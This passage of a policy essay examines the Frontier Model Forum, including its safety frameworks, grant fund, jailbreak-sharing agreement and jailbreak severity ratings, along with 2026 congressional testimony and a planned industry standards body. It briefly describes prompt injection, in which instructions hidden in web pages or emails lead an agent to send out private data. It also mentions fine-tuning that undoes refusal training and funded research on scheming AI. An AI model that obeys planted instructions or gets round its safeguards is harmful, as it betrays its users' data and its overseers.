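If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds mitigations. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, use other software to detect and block misuse, limit who has access, or help governments and others build defenses. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the weaknesses of these methods in its June 2025 report on them. Filtering out everything about pathogens would make a model less useful for vaccine research, and a user can sometimes supply the missing information in a prompt. A few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal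 training. Developers therefore combine several methods and test them separately and together.

If the safeguards still aren't good enough, the company is supposed to act, for example by restricting further development and public release until they are. According to the Forum's 2024 brief, every framework that existed at the time included this commitment.

The strength of the commitment depends on what a company compares its model with. It could measure risk against a fixed point, such as the world in 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that the second method allows "risk creep." For example, if every framework allows an increase of up to 10 percent, five developers could in turn release models that each make an attack 8 percent easier than it was before. All five would be within the limit, but the attack would be about 47 percent easier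 than at the start.

A fixed standard has the opposite problem, because a careful company may fall behind rivals that ignore it. Several members have responded by making some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. According to the Forum's June 2025 report, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It would have to say so publicly, confirm that overall risk would not meaningfully rise and remain more protective than that company. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its first assessment but could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Google said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

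These clauses are understandable, but they could let one reckless developer loosen the commitments of several others. The Forum suggests that companies could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. That would keep any one company from falling below the rest, though it would give no company a reason to raise the standard.

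### Outside assessment and the critics' grades

The last element is assessment by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for it. Outsiders can confirm a company's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. They can also supply expertise the company lacks, though they are then helping with the company's assessment more than checking it.

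The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and says it can complement internal work but not replace it. It also says few organizations can do the work well and no technical standards exist for it yet. Companies decide when to invite assessors and how much to show them. Some limits make sense, since an assessor with access to a model's weights could leak them, but a company can also use its discretion to avoid awkward questions.

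In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a much less flattering account of what companies do. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight experts graded eight companies, including four Forum members. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta got a D+. The experts did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which were also Forum members.

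The panel found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice. Companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for mitigation, and their outside reviewers were not fully independent. The panel advised Google DeepMind to make sure it did not handpick and pay its evaluators.

Grades like these depend on how strict the graders are, and the institute favors stronger regulation. But its criticism of thresholds is hard to dismiss, because the Forum had called for clear thresholds a year earlier. The two organizations differ on independent oversight. The Forum asked companies to specify external oversight only "as appropriate," so a company could follow the Forum's advice and still fail the panel's test.

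Three of the four Forum members scored above every non-member on frameworks, while Meta tied with xAI. These scores don't show that membership improves a company's practices, because the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks before the Forum had published any advice on them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose and places the five Forum members it covers in the middle of the field. Its proposed explanation is that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that is right, voluntary guidance will bring most of them up to a respectable level but no higher.

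Laws may change this. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to describe in detail how they handle each element of their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). Penalties can exceed $1 million.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund pays researchers outside the companies to study frontier models. Its money comes from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian began in April 2024 with researchers it had approached, and would fund work only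 on models already deployed. That rule excluded research on unreleased models, where a warning might be most useful.

The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior by AI. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The fund asked for second-round proposals in late 2024 and received more than 100, but did not award the grants until November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects including Apollo Research's monitors for AI agents that may be scheming, and a Morgan State University study of how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools.

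By then the Forum had taken over the fund from Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum had previously stressed that Meridian administered the fund independently. Now the companies' association manages grants for research that may embarrass those companies. There is no obvious sign of favoritism in the list of second-round grantees, several of which specialize in finding faults in AI systems. Even so, the change removed a safeguard, and the Forum has not said whether the advisory committee meant to support Meridian's work still exists.

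In his annual letter, Meserole wrote that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund, but the two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. The difference may be money set aside for later grants, since "allocated" can mean less than "awarded," or it may include the cost of running the fund. The annual report mentions "direct funding to grantees" in addition to the fund, without giving an amount. That funding probably doesn't explain the difference, because Meserole described the money as allocated through the partnership.

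The size of the fund is also unclear. The annual report calls it a $12 million initiative, while the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives "$10 million+." If the larger figure is right, up to $2.8 million remained after the second round, less any running costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. Meserole's letter presents the total as part of the past year's progress, although the first round began in 2024 and some of the money came from philanthropists. These discrepancies are small, and a short table of income and grants would clear them up.

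The best-known result of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio developed. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research, many of which arise when an experiment goes wrong. Experts have checked the questions, which combine text with original photographs and microscope images. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use the test.

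It is a good example of a bottleneck assessment. Published papers may explain how an experiment should work, but a novice also needs to know what went wrong when it fails, such as why the cells in a dish died. A model that can answer such questions might remove one obstacle to dangerous work. A high score wouldn't prove that a novice could complete the work with the model's help, because laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and manual skill. Measuring that would require a simulation with human participants.

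### Sharing information among competitors

A jailbreak is a reproducible way of getting a model to give what its safeguards are meant to withhold. A jailbreak that one company discovers may also work on its competitors' models, so they would benefit from a warning. But companies that exchange information with rivals have to worry about antitrust law and trade secrets, and a warning may also reveal an embarrassing weakness.

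The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. On March 28, 2025, it announced that all six had signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
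| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of an intrusion |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, model autonomy |

Meserole called responsible disclosure "core to our mission" and said he hoped to build on the agreement to support the wider field. At the time only members could take part, though the Forum's founding mandate covered governments and other interested groups as well as companies.

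In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that its members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling "dual-use" prompts, which ask for biological or cybersecurity information that could serve good or bad purposes. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

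The update contains no numbers or examples. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, whether all six contributed, how quickly anyone fixed a problem or whether a warning ever prevented harm. Because the agreement is voluntary, they also can't tell what a company withheld. A firm that found a dangerous capability shortly before a launch would have commercial reasons not to report it.

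Some of the secrecy is necessary, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, the number of members that submitted any and the typical time to a fix without helping anyone break into a model. Legal concerns, as well as security, may partly explain why it has not. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum wrote that legal ambiguity about what companies may share can complicate or undermine sharing.

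## Testimony to Congress and the debate over self-regulation in 2026

A few weeks later, on June 4, 2026, Meserole raised the complaint about legal ambiguity in testimony before the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. His ten-page submission, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), is his fullest signed statement of his views on frontier AI.

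Much of the hearing concerned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had given it only to selected organizations, to let them repair their systems first. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to such models, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

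Meserole said he had joined the Forum because he believed that, as models became more powerful, the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for learning what the companies knew. He then said that AI's hacking abilities had grown in line with a long-standing trend, that they put critical infrastructure at risk, and that people already had good ways of managing the risk.

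### Was Mythos on trend?

Meserole's main evidence for the trend was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems reported in open-source software. In early 2025, a team of AI security researchers forecast that the best score would rise from roughly 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models scored around 80 percent, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for Mythos in April. Meserole called the forecast "largely on point," which is fair for a prediction made a year ahead.

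But the benchmark can't show much about a sudden jump, because no model can score above 100 percent. A model slightly ahead of the trend and a model far ahead of it would get similar scores. In February 2026 OpenAI also said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could lower them.

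Meserole also listed flaws that AI had found in real software. In summer 2024, an AI agent found and patched one in SQLite, a widely used database, during a challenge run by a US military research agency. In spring 2025, Berkeley researchers used the leading models of the time to find 15 previously unknown flaws. That August, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20 more.

Another witness, Jack Cable of the software security company Corridor, gave a later figure, saying Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos. The count took a year to go from one to 20 and about ten months to go from 20 to 1,500. This faster growth doesn't prove that the model suddenly improved, since the number of flaws found also depends on how much software people search and how much computing they pay for.

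Meserole's argument also conflates finding software flaws with exploiting them, which is a different skill. He told the subcommittee that models' ability to "identify and exploit vulnerabilities" was "clearly in line with empirical forecasts from over a year ago." However, SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair software, and his list of discoveries is mostly about finding flaws. Neither measures exploitation. He was probably right about general programming and may have been right about finding flaws. But he gave no forecast for exploitation, which attackers need most, so his evidence doesn't show whether progress there matched expectations.

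Meserole's argument that officials should have been better prepared doesn't depend on the answer to that question. He said this was the third time in three or four years that a new model had surprised policymakers but not experts, after ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. He wanted closer contact between companies and government to prevent another such surprise. But closer contact would only partly solve the problem if some abilities arrive earlier than experts expect. For example, a utility that plans to replace its old software in the autumn needs to know if the danger will come in the spring.

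### Attackers and adversarial distillation

The other witnesses largely agreed with Meserole that attackers were already using AI. He said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced agents to scout targets, break in, move through networks and steal data. One attacker had built malware that used general-purpose models to write malicious functions as needed. Less skilled criminals were selling ransomware written with AI.

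Meserole worried especially about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. Many have weak defenses but were never worth a skilled attacker's time. If AI does most of the work, a small water company may become worth attacking. He conceded in a footnote that nobody yet knows which kinds of attackers will benefit most.

He thought adversarial distillation made all these threats worse. In distillation, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone does it on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms. The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, such as the provider's software for detecting misuse.

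Meserole saw two dangers in distillation. Foreign rivals could use it to improve their AI faster and then use that AI against the United States, and openly releasing a distilled model would also give its abilities to criminals. He told the subcommittee that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading American models but now took only about four to six. A large ecosystem for distilling American models had grown up over the same period, and he thought the two developments were related.

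Distillation may well be related to the narrowing gap, but Meserole's evidence doesn't show how much of the change it caused. Foreign developers also do their own research and buy chips. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, objected to the sale of advanced American chips to China. To show the extent of distillation, Meserole cited reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are all Forum members and all lose business to cheap imitators. The reports may be accurate, and these companies are in the best position to see suspicious use of their models, but outside confirmation would help.

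Distillation also complicates Meserole's 2018 suggestion that the United States and China trade fairly freely in AI applications while restricting hardware. A foreign customer can use an American model's answers to train a competitor, so selling the application can give away some of what the hardware controls protect.

In his written testimony he went further and said any effort to secure critical infrastructure "will be ineffective" unless the country also dealt with distillation. This is too strong, because a hospital that fixes its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the subcommittee that criminals without access to the newest models were already writing exploits by building their own software around less powerful ones.

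Cable instead asked the government to support American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He said companies chose Chinese ones because no American open-weight model was as good. Such support might reduce dependence on China, but it would do little about misuse, because people can remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too. When a congressman asked Meserole whether the country needed this kind of strategy, he declined to answer, saying that the Forum works on safety and security, not on how companies develop models.

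### Advice without advocacy

Meserole recommended managing the risks by letting defenders use advanced models before attackers do. AI can find flaws, draft and test repairs, sort through security alerts and rewrite old code in safer languages. Anthropic and OpenAI had already started programs to give trusted defenders access. But Cable said that only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos had been fixed, so defenders who learn about flaws first don't necessarily fix them in time.

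Meserole said that an AI agent is risky if it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted material and can send messages outside the organization. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page or email to get the agent to send out the private data. For higher-risk uses, he suggested that no agent should have all three abilities, though he acknowledged this would make agents less useful.

Meserole urged officials to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones. These include companies' voluntary arrangements with the US government, the older groups that many industries use to share information about cyber threats, and the agreement among the Forum's members. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and on when the government might have to publish what they tell it in confidence.

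Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made Forum members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had never discussed how to counter it. Their caution is understandable, because a court may treat an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers as an illegal boycott. Clearer rules could let the companies warn one another about real abuse, but officials would need to write them narrowly so that the companies could not also use them against legitimate rivals.

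He also asked for better evaluations. Models now score so highly on many public hacking tests that the results measure little further progress. He wanted harder tests based on realistic attacks, and studies of how much a model helps human operators. The request is sensible, but the limits of current tests weaken his argument about the trend. He had noted that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common hacking test, but a perfect score cannot show how much further the model's abilities extend.

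In 2020, as a Brookings scholar, Meserole had asked for specific export controls in testimony to a federal commission. This time he said he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures," and cited the Forum's policy against lobbying. He kept the promise in a narrow sense, since he endorsed no bill and federal lobbying law doesn't count testimony to a committee as lobbying. When Magaziner asked whether the government should make the vetting of new models mandatory, Cable defended the voluntary approach, but Meserole did not respond. When Magaziner later asked which agency should do the vetting, Meserole praised the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Commerce Department, but did not say it should do the vetting.

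Meserole promised to avoid "specific policy measures," but he did advocate policies in a broader sense. He told Congress to build on existing channels "rather than creating entirely new" ones, which favors organizations that already exist, including his own. He also asked for clearer antitrust guidance, which the Forum's members would welcome. There is nothing improper about this, and some of the advice is good, but the testimony is not a neutral briefing.

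### The case against voluntary rules

Magaziner thought the country had been lucky with Mythos. Anthropic had warned the government and let important companies repair their systems, but nothing had required it to. Another developer might sell a similar model to the highest bidder. He said leaving the decision to companies amounted to "crossing our fingers." Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. She praised an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

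Cable replied that openly available models were only a couple of months behind, so attackers would soon have similar abilities anyway. He is right that vetting one company's model would not keep a dangerous ability from attackers for long, but a couple of months can matter. Magaziner said large financial institutions had told him they used Mythos to find thousands of vulnerabilities they hadn't known about. A delay gives them time to fix some of these, and a rule would secure that delay more reliably than the goodwill of whichever company is ahead.

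Joyce, speaking for Google, a Forum member, said that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well. She did not name a particular rule, but she was more willing than Meserole to say that there should be regulation.

### Rating jailbreaks

In the fall of 2026, the Forum released a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that get around a model's safeguards against hacking. Some jailbreaks produce only answers of little practical use, while others could give criminals dangerous abilities. Without a shared method, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on minor problems before addressing serious ones.

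According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score each jailbreak in four categories and combine the scores. Capability gain and capability scope describe what the jailbreak unlocks. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how easily people could use and find it. The ease of discovery score could go out of date quickly, because a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to discover is easy to find once someone posts it online.

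Anthropic had earlier published a draft of its own severity framework, which it worked on with partners in its program for defenders. The Forum's announcement includes supporting statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. It does not quote Meserole. The Forum calls this version preliminary and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is accepting public comments until December 21, 2026.

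A shared scale would help with one complaint from outside researchers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act at all. An agreed scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious finding. But a rating doesn't oblige anyone to fix anything, and the Forum's announcement sets no deadlines for repairs.

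### A Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Meanwhile, three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had begun talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

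The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting.

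The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Its organizers had not decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They were considering several well-known people for its leadership, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not approached all of them. 李 does not mention Meserole as a candidate.

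The plan is modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The Authority, by contrast, would have no government supervisor, and Stan reports that the companies had not set out its enforcement powers. Without such powers, it would be more like the Forum than like FINRA.

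There is a reasonable case for trying anyway. The companies understand their models better than most officials do, they can act while Congress is deadlocked, and a certified auditor would be better than one a company simply picks. The government could also adopt the standards later instead of starting from nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) sensibly argues that the success of a FINRA-style body will depend on early design choices. Elham Tabassi, one of its three authors, now directs the Brookings initiative that Meserole used to lead.

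Critics say companies should not police themselves. Stan cites Bill Gates, who said self-regulation was not enough for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have government agencies define levels of danger and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face real consequences. This plan would address the conflict of interest more directly than the Authority would, but the government would have to recruit enough examiners who understand the technology.

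Other critics, some of them in the industry, fear that the Authority will hold back smaller firms and open-source developers, because it would decide which models count as frontier models and need evaluation. Both criticisms could be right, since standards that the founders already meet would require little change from them but a lot from newcomers.

Accounts of the plan describe no formal tie between the Authority and the Forum. 李 notes that their aims are similar, but that the Authority is supposed to be better able to carry out its decisions and take part directly in testing. Meta may be one reason for a separate body. It has a seat on the Forum's board, its chief executive reportedly opposed the idea, and the organizers don't expect the first evaluations to cover its models. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, and said companies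 and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to answer public concern.

In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which sets out a path toward a self-regulatory standard. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions open. By early December the three companies had apparently not launched the Authority.

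Meserole does not appear to have commented publicly on the plan. In June he told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch." He was discussing channels for sharing information, so his remark doesn't necessarily mean he opposes a new standards body, but three of the Forum's founding members have since chosen to start one. The Forum's page for his testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), identifies him as executive director, and there has been no sign since that he has left the post.
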